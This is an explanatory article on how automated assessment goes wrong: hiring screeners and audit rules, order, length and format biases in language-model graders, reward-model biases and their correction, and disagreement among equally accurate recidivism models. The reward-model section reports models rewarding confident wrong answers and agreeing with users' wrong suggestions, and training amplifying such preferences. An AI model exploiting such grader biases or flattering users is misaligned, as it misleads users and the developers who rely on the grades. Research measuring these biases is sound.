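Futurism, summarising a longer Wired article, reports that Markey spent months trying to find out whether software had penalised him for that classification. He suspected Cortex, a tool that condenses application documents into a dashboard. Its maker, Thalamus, told Wired that about 1,500 residency programmes use it. After many experiments, Markey found that applications with "voluntary" leaves scored significantly lower than those that described the medical circumstances accurately.

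Markey was trying to reverse-engineer Cortex from outside, though Futurism presents his result as evidence about how Cortex grades applications. In such a simulation, the experimenter chooses the model and instructions that produce the scores, and a language model's scores can shift with the format of the instructions as well as with the applicant's words. His result makes it plausible that a screening tool could penalise the word "voluntary", but it doesn't show that Cortex did, or that Cortex gave him a score at all.

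The hospitals' responses don't settle the matter either. Only five of the 82 programmes confirmed that they were not using Cortex, and it is unclear how many of the others were. Markey later emailed programme administrators directly, received ten offers and got a place in psychiatry at Columbia University. The emails could have helped even if no software had marked him down, though Futurism treats the offers as conclusive evidence that it had, because a personal email attracts attention and gives an applicant another chance to explain himself.

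Thalamus denied that it had scored or ranked any applicants by algorithm in that cycle. According to Thalamus' *AI Hub*, its products do not automatically filter, select or reject applicants. However, the page's description of Cortex is confusing, because it lists the tool under "Live AI" and then says that the tool has no AI features currently in use. The page also describes a badge that marks applicants whose personal statements show an interest in an academic career, and a separate Thalamus article explains that a large language model analyzes the statements for this. Thalamus' *Cortex Application Screening* advertises "centralized scoring and notes", which may only mean a shared place for reviewers to record their own scores.

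There is better evidence of a different problem with Cortex, which showed inaccurate letter grades for some applicants. Futurism cites an editorial in the medical journal *Laryngoscope* about "persistent errors" in the tool. Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) addresses the accuracy of its converted grades. Anyone with the original transcript can find a wrong grade, but testing whether the word "voluntary" matters requires access to the real tool. The tester would have to change the word in a set of applications, process both versions several times and check whether anything on the dashboard changes.

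### Four million applications

Individual applicants rarely have that kind of access, but researchers sometimes obtain a company's records. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games from the company pymetrics that were designed to measure traits such as altruism, planning ability and willingness to take risks.

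For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database, based on how they played its games. One model could serve several positions, and 42 models screened applicants for more than one company. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5, and employers usually rejected the rest without further consideration. The researchers did not test whether the games predict how well people do a job.

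American regulators compare groups by their impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between Black and White applicants, is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, so it does not count as adverse impact. This agrees with an earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers.

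The result changes when each position is examined separately, as American employment rules require. Screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data on this group, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. It had an adverse impact on Asian applicants in 5.3% of 883 positions, and these positions received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group in those positions, about 40,800 more of their applications would have passed.

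Pooling results across positions can hide a large disparity in one of them. In an invented example, ten positions each receive the same number of applications from two groups. For nine positions, the system recommends 60% of group 1 and 57% of group 2. For the tenth, it recommends 60% and 30%, an impact ratio of 0.5. Group 2's pooled rate across all ten positions is 54.3%, which gives a ratio of about 0.90, close to the real figure.

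Opposite disparities in different positions can also cancel out when results are pooled. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In the pymetrics data, dilution probably mattered more than cancellation, since only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on White applicants.

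Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, as does testing many details of a CV. Correcting for this lowered the share of positions counted as having an adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. The researchers still expect that they underestimated the total, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and they excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did.

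### One set of games, many rejections

The pymetrics models were deterministic, so running one again on the same data would give the same score. But pymetrics stored each applicant's results from its games and reused them for 330 days. If someone played badly because of a headache, those results could count against them in every application during that period. Rescoring the stored results would not reveal this problem, so a tester would need to have the same people play the games again.

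Bommasani and colleagues found that rejections clustered on the same applicants. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with about 3% if every rejection had been independent at the average rate of 41.8%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% still received none.

We should expect some clustering from any reasonable selection, because less suitable applicants will do worse everywhere. The researchers compare their result with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and rejections looked independent. But the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in suitability that would cause clustering among real people. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the clustering comes from using a single vendor.

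In a simulation, 495 models scored 939 of the applicants. Each applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models, so nobody was unsuitable for every job. But to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, people would have to apply to about 25 jobs of the kind that similar applicants chose, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### What the hiring rules require

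New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from screening candidates with an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these. If the tool produces scores instead of recommendations, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows employers to keep using a tool with poor results, although other discrimination laws still apply.

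Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and position-by-position ratios, and that it allows audits to use a vendor's data from several employers. An audit of pymetrics that pooled such data could have reported a ratio of 0.90 and missed the disparities in individual positions. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research showing that employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers them.

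British data protection law instead focuses on the individual decision. If an employer makes a significant decision about a candidate without meaningful human involvement, it must tell her about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Privacy International quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as saying that the degree and quality of human review help determine whether a tool makes the decision or only supports it. A decision would therefore still be automated if the recruiter approved every score without looking at the CV.

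The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* also gives examples of unfair results not directly related to sex or race. Software may exclude people who live too far away, even if they intend to move, or people whose serious illness left gaps in their CVs. The second example closely resembles Markey's worry. The guidance covers partly automated decisions too, so an employer can't dismiss such problems because a recruiter makes the final choice.

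### What a group-level audit cannot detect

A tool that ignored applications and recommended people at random would do very well in a New York audit, because every group would have about the same selection rate and the impact ratios would be close to 1. For the same reason, the audit can't detect that a CV scores 5.5 on one run and 7.23 on the next if the variation affects all groups equally.

Consistent but irrelevant rules can also pass an impact-ratio test. Suppose 40% of the applicants in every group have a bookshelf behind them, and the software recommends only those people. The impact ratio is exactly 1, although every decision depends on the bookshelf. A preference for machine-written CVs wouldn't affect the ratio either if all groups used ChatGPT to the same extent.

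An audit may miss even a rule that disadvantages a particular group if the auditor doesn't record who belongs to that group. Local Law 144 doesn't require comparisons by religion or disability. A penalty for wearing a headscarf might still show up in the figures for sex or ethnicity, but a penalty for taking medical leave could easily have no effect on either.

Paired-input tests can find these rules, but only if someone first suspects the detail involved. Editing one game result at a time could not have revealed the disparities in the pymetrics data, so auditors need group comparisons as well as paired tests. Group comparisons require only records of past results for each position. Paired tests and repeated runs require access to the tool itself, and New York's law does not require vendors to give auditors that access for this purpose.

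## Language models as graders: format, order and length

Developers of language models have more text to assess than people have time to read, so they often get another language model to grade it. They use the grades to rank models, pick the best of several draft answers and train new models. The grades can change with details that should not affect them, such as the spacing of the instructions or the order of the answers.

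### How a language model grades

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In a pairwise comparison, the grader receives a question, two answers and an instruction to reply "A" or "B". Its verdict depends on the probabilities it gives to those two tokens. A grader can also score one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 5, often using a rubric (a list of criteria).

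A reward model is a grader built for training. Developers usually take a language model and replace its last step with one that outputs a single number, the reward r. They fit it to pairs of answers that people have compared, typically by treating the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B), as the log odds that a person prefers answer A to answer B. If A's reward is 0.2 higher, the model predicts that 55% of people will prefer A, and if it is 2 higher, 88%. Developers then train a second model to write answers that earn high rewards. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) credits this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, with making models such as ChatGPT more helpful.

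### The early experiments

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model's accuracy changes with the spacing, punctuation, capitalization and numbering style of the prompt. They tested GPT-3.5, three sizes of LLaMA-2 and two versions of Falcon-7B on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task, they kept the instruction, the worked examples and their order the same.

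With ten random formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. On one task, adding a space after each double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8%. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats. A format that worked well for one model did not necessarily work well for another. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would win by at least two points in a different format.

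Early studies tested for order effects by giving graders the same two answers twice and changing only which came first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier results in which the verdict changed for 25 to 50% of pairs. Length is harder to isolate, because a longer answer usually contains more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes studies from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality. Reward models also scored longer answers higher when the extra text did not make them more helpful.

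### A grader that always picks the first answer

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on 100 questions and always puts the new model's answer first, labeled "A". The grader replies "A" every time, regardless of content, so the new model wins 100 to 0. Running the test again gives the same result, which makes the grader look reliable. When the developer swaps the answers, the old model wins 100 to 0, which shows that the result depends on the order of the answers.

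In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report that they withdrew the first version of their test for graders because it always put the correct answer first. A grader that always replied "A" scored the same as a perfect one. The new version shows each pair in both orders, so such a grader scores 50%.

Most graders respond to both content and order. As a simple model, let q be how much better the new answer is and b the advantage of coming first, both in log odds. The log odds of choosing the new answer are then q + b if it comes first and q − b if it comes second. With b = 1, the probabilities are:

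| Advantage of the new answer (q) | Chosen when first | Chosen when second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% |

A grader that always gives the more probable verdict would contradict itself on the first two pairs but not on the third. This agrees with the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reports that order matters most when the answers are close in quality.

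The developer can count contradictory verdicts as ties or average the two probabilities. For the second pair, the average is 60%, close to the 62% that a grader with no order effect would give. Swapping the answers is a paired-input test that also partly corrects the order effect. It doesn't detect or correct the effects of length or layout, because those stay with the answer when it moves.

### Order effects are smaller but still present

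Norman and his co-authors tested 21 graders, the newest released in March 2026. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent when the researchers repeated a comparison, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

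A grader can have only a small overall preference for one position and still change many verdicts when the order of the answers changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Across the 16 graders tested for this, a median of 9% of verdicts changed with the order on MT-Bench, a common set of chatbot answers, and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Both are well below the earlier 25 to 50%, although the questions differed. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not apply to graders that reason first.

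Whether a grader favours the first or second answer can change with the material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model favoured the second in 273 of the 329 cases where order affected the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases and favoured the second answer in 794 of them, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had only 142 such cases in total. A developer therefore can't correct a grader by subtracting a fixed bonus for first place.

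Small models can still be very inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that when the order of two answers was swapped, the verdict failed to reverse as it should in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Scoring answers one at a time avoids this problem, but the order of the rubric can then affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that switching from a fixed rubric order to a balanced one changed the top-ranked answer in 21 to 38% of cases, even for the grader with the least overall preference.

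### Length and layout

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five graders on pairs of answers written so that the correct verdict was a tie. In one set, the second answer said the same thing as the first at about 2.8 times the length. In another, one answer was plain prose and the other used markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference.

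| Grader | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The same graders had order effects of at most 0.04, but Soumik measured those with two identical answers, which are easy to recognise as a tie.

Norman and colleagues reached a different conclusion about length. They tested 21 models as graders, including all five of these, and for every grader the correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the verdict was below 0.011. They used ordinary answers from MT-Bench instead of padded ones, and they caution that they tried only one rubric and one measure of length.

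That near-zero correlation is hard to accept as evidence that length no longer matters, because even a grader that judges only quality should show a clear correlation. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that human raters chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of the MT-Bench comparisons they used. A grader that agreed with people 83% of the time, which is typical of Norman's results, would choose the longer answer in about 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.17 = 63% of pairs if its errors were unrelated to length. The padded pairs are better evidence because they hold the content fixed, although there were only 50 of them.

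### Does format still matter?

Format effects remained large in some recent tests. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, varied by 18 to 29 points for three small open models. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with the best character and 33.0% with the worst. Its average was 69.3%, so the worst character was an exception. In Llama 3.1, the only family tested at two sizes, the larger model was no less sensitive. Its gap on common-sense questions was 40 points, compared with 29 for the smaller model.

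Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings. Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across the wordings when a program scored it from the probabilities of the answer options, but only 0.5 points when another language model graded the written answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly found, in 140,000 outputs from four models, that differences in accuracy between formats largely reflected whether a program could extract the answer.

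An average can stay steady across wordings even when individual answers change. In a sample of answers from Hua's study that people checked, the answers to 73% of the questions were either all correct or all incorrect across the 12 wordings. For the other 27%, correctness depended on the wording.

On newer models, format seems to matter more for long inputs than for short ones. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Format made little difference to whether they followed a list of rules, and none followed every rule once there were 80. But when the prompt contained a 128,000-token document, one model's accuracy in recalling facts from it differed by up to 48 points between formats. No format was best for every model. The study has a single author and has not been peer reviewed.

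A grader's verdict can also change with the wording of its instruction. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 graders the same item under two instructions with the same meaning, and repeated each instruction to measure how often the verdict changed without any rewording. Claude Haiku gave a summary the same rating for coherence 99.8% of the time when the instruction was identical and 79.2% when it was reworded. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points for these five-point ratings and by 3 to 6 points for the three tasks with only two possible verdicts. Among newer models, agreement on the coherence ratings fell by 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 18 for Claude Opus 4.7.

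### Three sources of irrelevant preferences

An extra space or a different separator changes the sequence of tokens, and so every calculation behind the next token's probability. Sclar and colleagues used LLaMA-2's internal numbers to identify which of ten formats a prompt was in, with at least 98% accuracy. Su and colleagues found that, in a dictionary look-up task, separators that worked well increased the model's attention to the tokens it needed, meaning the weight it gave them when processing later tokens. This helps explain how a separator can affect an answer, but not why one character works better than another.

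A model can also learn a preference for a style from its training text. If careful explanations in that text often have headings and fluent sentences, the model can come to associate those features with quality. Graders may also favour familiar text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes evidence that they favour text to which they assign a high probability, which might also explain the preference for machine-written CVs.

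Reward models can also pick up arbitrary-looking preferences from the human comparisons they learn from. Raters may choose longer answers because they contain more information, but length is easier for a model to measure, so the model can learn to reward length instead. Raters who can't check a fact may also choose the answer that sounds more certain, and the model would then learn to reward confidence even in wrong answers.

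### How training amplifies a small preference

Developers usually train the second model to earn a high average reward while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If c is the strength of that penalty, the best solution to the usual version of this problem is:

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B))/c)

Suppose confident and tentative answers are equally good, but the reward model scores confident ones 0.2 higher. In a single comparison, this gap produces the 55% preference from earlier. The original model writes confidently 10% of the time.

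| Strength of the penalty (c) | Confident answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 86% |

With a weak penalty, a slight preference in the grader becomes the second model's normal way of writing, so a preference that hardly affects the grader's accuracy can have a large effect on the model it trains. The effect may be smaller in practice, because training may stop before it reaches the formula's solution and differences in answer quality may outweigh the bonus for confidence.

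Training also creates a distribution shift. Confident answers were fairly rare in the human comparisons but are common among the answers the reward model must now score. Its ratings of these answers may be less reliable, so developers need to collect new human comparisons as the second model changes.

### Finding and correcting preferences in reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five reward models, four of them recent. To test for length bias, they paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones that were either concise (about 170 words) or verbose (about 480). The oldest model chose the correct answer more often when it was verbose. Several of the newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was verbose, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier preference for length.

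All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer preceded by an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Scores also depended on the position of the correct option in a list, and they correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of particular language models. The researchers say these last two preferences were new for reward models.

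Their correction works on the list of numbers h that a reward model computes just before it produces the reward. For length, they average h over verbose answers and over concise answers to the same questions, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction p. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

If h is (2, 3) and p is (0, 1), the result is (2, 0). The final calculation can no longer use anything stored in the direction of p.

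For the oldest model, the correction reduced the correlation between length and reward on a separate set of answers from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models on a general test fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the share of correct choices hardly improved, rising from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In two of the models, stated confidence was somewhat related to whether an answer was correct. Correcting for confidence at full strength weakened that relation considerably, while correcting at half strength preserved or improved it.

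When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models could otherwise judge correctly, the five models favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases. The method could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues also did not train language models on the corrected rewards, so their study doesn't show how much of each preference such a model would acquire.

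Other corrections work without the developer naming the preference in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, tested those explanations with altered answers, and found six possible unwanted preferences. Retraining on examples built to counter such preferences improved three reward models on two tests of bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead edits only the final scoring step and chooses the edits separately for each new dataset. Across five reward models, its average gains on three tests were 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points.

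When comparing finished models, developers can correct for length with a regression that predicts the grader's verdicts from two terms, one for the pair of models and one for the difference in length between their answers. They then calculate the result as if the lengths were equal. This removes the advantage gained by padding, but it can also penalise a model whose answers are longer because they are more complete.

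### When style is part of quality

A preference for longer answers is reasonable when the extra text is useful. Soumik also gave the five graders pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off, and they chose the complete one in 88 to 100% of cases. The two graders that did not favour padding could therefore still distinguish complete answers from cut-off ones.

The best layout depends on the reader and the purpose. Numbered steps help someone install a printer, but would be out of place in a letter of condolence and useless in an answer read aloud. In a sample of 30 of Soumik's pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model graders chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The sample is too small to tell whether people had any preference, but it suggests that the graders preferred markdown much more strongly than people did.

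A developer can therefore decide how much a style should count by keeping the content fixed and asking the people who will use the answers. Confidence needs a different test, because readers may like a confident answer that is wrong. Fein and colleagues propose that, on questions a reward model can judge, it should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hesitant correct one, a hesitant wrong one and a direct wrong one. Checking a grader against this ranking requires questions with known answers, so it is much harder for advice or essays than for arithmetic.

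## Reoffending scores: equally accurate models that disagree

A prison service that wants to predict who will reoffend can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but disagree about some people. This is called predictive multiplicity, and it is the element of chance in the invented example of the midnight loan. Each model always gives the same person the same prediction, unlike the recruitment software that scored the same CV differently on different runs. The disagreement therefore becomes visible only when somebody trains a second model.

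### Twenty people out of a hundred

Suppose two models predict which of 100 released prisoners will reoffend, and each is right about 90 of them. If both are wrong about the same ten people, they agree about everyone, because there are only two possible predictions. If they are wrong about different people, they disagree about 20. In general:

disagreement = error of A + error of B − 2 × share of people both get wrong

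Accuracy figures provide the first two terms but not the third, so they can't show how much two models disagree.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start with a baseline model h₀, the most accurate one available, and a tolerance ε. They then consider every model of the same type that is almost as accurate:

S(ε) = all models h with error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε

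Researchers often call this the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. The set includes models that do slightly worse than the best one on the training data because they may do better in use.

Marx and his co-authors measure disagreement within this set in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced h₀ with one other model. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set contradicts h₀:

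discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of people, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are ten models, each wrong about a different ten of the 100 prisoners. Replacing the baseline with any other model changes 20 predictions, so discrepancy is 20%. But for every prisoner, at least one other model's prediction differs from the baseline's, so ambiguity is 100%.

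Discrepancy cannexceed 2 × error(h₀) + ε. With an error rate of 10% and a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit is 21%. Ambiguity can far exceed this limit, as it does with the ten models.

Marx and colleagues calculated both measures on records of American defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. The news organisation ProPublica had published the records in 2016. With a tolerance of 1%, switching to a single competing model could change the predictions for over 17% of people, and 44% had predictions that depended on which model was chosen. The researchers argue that these people should have a say in which model is used and be able to contest their predictions.

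The 44% is a worst-case figure. For each person, the program searched for the most accurate linear model that classified that person differently from the baseline. The figure therefore measures how many people such a model exists for, but not how likely a developer would be to choose it. It also includes any change of category, even if the underlying risk estimate barely moved across the cut-off. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts a conflict only if the estimate changes by at least a chosen amount, which can be set differently for a hospital and a court.

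### How often retraining changes the answer

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, a different team from the Cooper of the pneumonia studies, measured something closer to what happens when a developer trains a model. Self-consistency is the probability that two models agree about a person if the same training procedure produced both from different random samples of data. To estimate it, the researchers train B models on resampled versions of the training data. If B₀ of them predict that a person will not reoffend and B₁ predict that he will, then:

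self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1))

With 100 models, a unanimous prediction gives 1, a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.82, and an even split gives about 0.5, the lowest possible value.

The researchers trained 101 random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the COMPAS data. About half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means the models split roughly 82 to 18 or more evenly on their predictions. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was effectively 0.5, an even split. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which covers the same research, puts that share at about 20%. A trained model's prediction for these people looks like any other, even though it was as uncertain as a coin toss before training.

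Self-consistency was almost identical across racial groups in the COMPAS data. In a dataset used to predict income, it was higher overall but lower for men than for women, so arbitrariness can affect one group more than another. Self-consistency does not measure accuracy, because all 101 models can make the same wrong prediction about someone.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a related measure, local discrepancy, which compares one model's prediction for a person with other models' predictions for slightly altered copies of that person's data. A high value means that a small change in the data, together with a change of model, often changes the prediction.

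### When only the random seed differs

A neural network's predictions can change even if the training data stay the same, because its random starting weights depend on a number called the random seed. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, tested how much this matters in medical imaging. They used five kinds of images, including chest X-rays and breast ultrasounds, and several network designs. For each combination, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer, for a total of 1,500 networks.

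Of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment, statistical tests could distinguish only two from the most accurate network in their group. Yet the networks often disagreed about individual patients, whose diagnosis could therefore depend on the seed. The share of images on which at least one of the 50 networks in a group gave a different diagnosis ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

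The 50% figure includes images on which only one of the 50 networks disagreed with the rest. The tests also do not prove that the networks were equally good. One design's accuracy on breast ultrasounds varied by up to 16% between seeds, and a test that cannot detect a difference that large probably has too few images to detect much. But developers of a diagnostic tool would face the same difficulty, because they would also have to choose a network using a limited number of images.

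More accurate networks disagreed less with each other. On breast ultrasounds, a larger version of one design raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images that all the networks diagnosed the same way rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger version was no more accurate, and agreement hardly changed.

### Seventy-eight models for Catalan prisons

Prisons in Catalonia have used the risk-assessment tool RisCanvi since 2009 to help decide matters such as parole and prison conditions. It is a logistic regression with 43 features. Twenty are fixed, such as the age at which someone began criminal activity, and 23 can change, such as level of education. Staff see the result as low, medium or high risk. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, June 2026) reports how much equally accurate alternatives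 to RisCanvi would disagree.

Singh and Castillo first had to establish who had reoffended. A person counts as a reoffender if they commit a new crime within five years of release and enter prison for it. Some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their earlier sentence, which doesn't count. Other tools avoid this problem by using new arrests, but an arrest is not a conviction, and arrest rates often differ between groups. Singh and Castillo wrote a program that applied the legal rules. Researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice checked random samples of its labels and explained the mistakes, and Singh and Castillo revised it until every label matched. The program then reproduced the official labels for releases between 2010 and 2015.

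The resulting dataset covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi's training data contained. Overall, 39% of the people reoffended. Singh and Castillo kept the 1,881 releases from 2019 for testing. For training, they used 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014, plus 1,958 people released between 2015 and 2018 who had already reoffended. They left out everyone else released in those four years because nobody could have known by 2019 whether these people would stay out of prison for five years. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data.

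The new models are scoring systems that add up whole-number points for each feature and compare the total with a cut-off. No weight can be negative, so progress in prison, such as completing more education, never raises a person's score. For each of ten random seeds, a program spent four hours searching for the most accurate scoring system. It then searched for others that were nearly as accurate and whose error rates differed as little as possible between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. With a tolerance of one percentage point, this produced 78 models.

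On average, two of the 78 models agreed about 91% of the people in the test data. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people, and most disagreements were about people close to the cut-off. Despite this agreement, the models' weights differed considerably for both fixed and changeable features.

### Why the worst case may overstate the problem

Singh and Castillo also calculated the lowest average agreement possible for models with a given error rate. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Suppose again that ten models are each wrong about ten of 100 prisoners. If exactly one model is wrong about each prisoner, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree about each prisoner, and average agreement is 80%. If all ten models are wrong about the same ten prisoners, agreement is 100%.

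The worst case is therefore the one in which errors are spread as evenly as possible:

average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)]/(K(K − 1)/2)

Here μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. The most accurate scoring systems were wrong about roughly 35% of the people released in 2019. For 78 models with that error rate, the formula guarantees only 54% agreement, far below 91%.

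The actual figure was higher because the models mostly made mistakes about the same people. This is plausible for reoffending, since almost any model will be wrong about someone who commits another crime despite having a stable family and a job offer. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra rules on weights and on error rates between groups also helped raise the figure, by excluding many models that were accurate enough.

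This result is compatible with the 44% in the COMPAS data because Marx and colleagues searched for a model that would change each person's prediction, while Singh and Castillo collected models without trying to make them disagree. Singh and Castillo leave open whether a targeted search would find more conflicts. Even among their 78 models, at least one disagreed with the others for more than 560 of the 1,881 people. A prison service that looks only at the 91% could easily miss how many people received conflicting predictions.

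### Do the differences reach the final decision?

In Catalonia, as in most places that use such scores, a person makes the final decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts*, tested whether differences between models still affect the outcome when a person decides. Their experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle.

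The researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. Their AUCs on held-out applications from 2020–21 were 0.869 and 0.878. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10, and the two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score to show, and the officers didn't know which model it came from.

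Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The estimated effect of showing the higher score was 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1, p = 0.21), so the experiment found no clear evidence that the choice of model affected final decisions. The effect also did not grow consistently with the gap between the two scores.

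Lee and colleagues rule out effects much larger than one percentage point, but not smaller ones. A one-point effect would still matter, because where only 4% of applicants get in, it would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter.

The experiment also doesn't show why the scores had so little effect. Officers may have ignored them, or used them but treated small differences as unimportant. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which the researchers take as a sign that the scores mattered. But the rates would have risen even if no officer had looked at the scores, because the models predict admission from many of the same records that officers read.

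The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and no score led to automatic rejection. Courts and prisons may use scores differently. Lee and colleagues cite research from Virginia in which higher risk scores led judges to impose longer sentences, and a randomised trial in which a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on judges. The admissions result is therefore weak evidence about how scores affect prisoners.

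### When arbitrariness becomes a wrong

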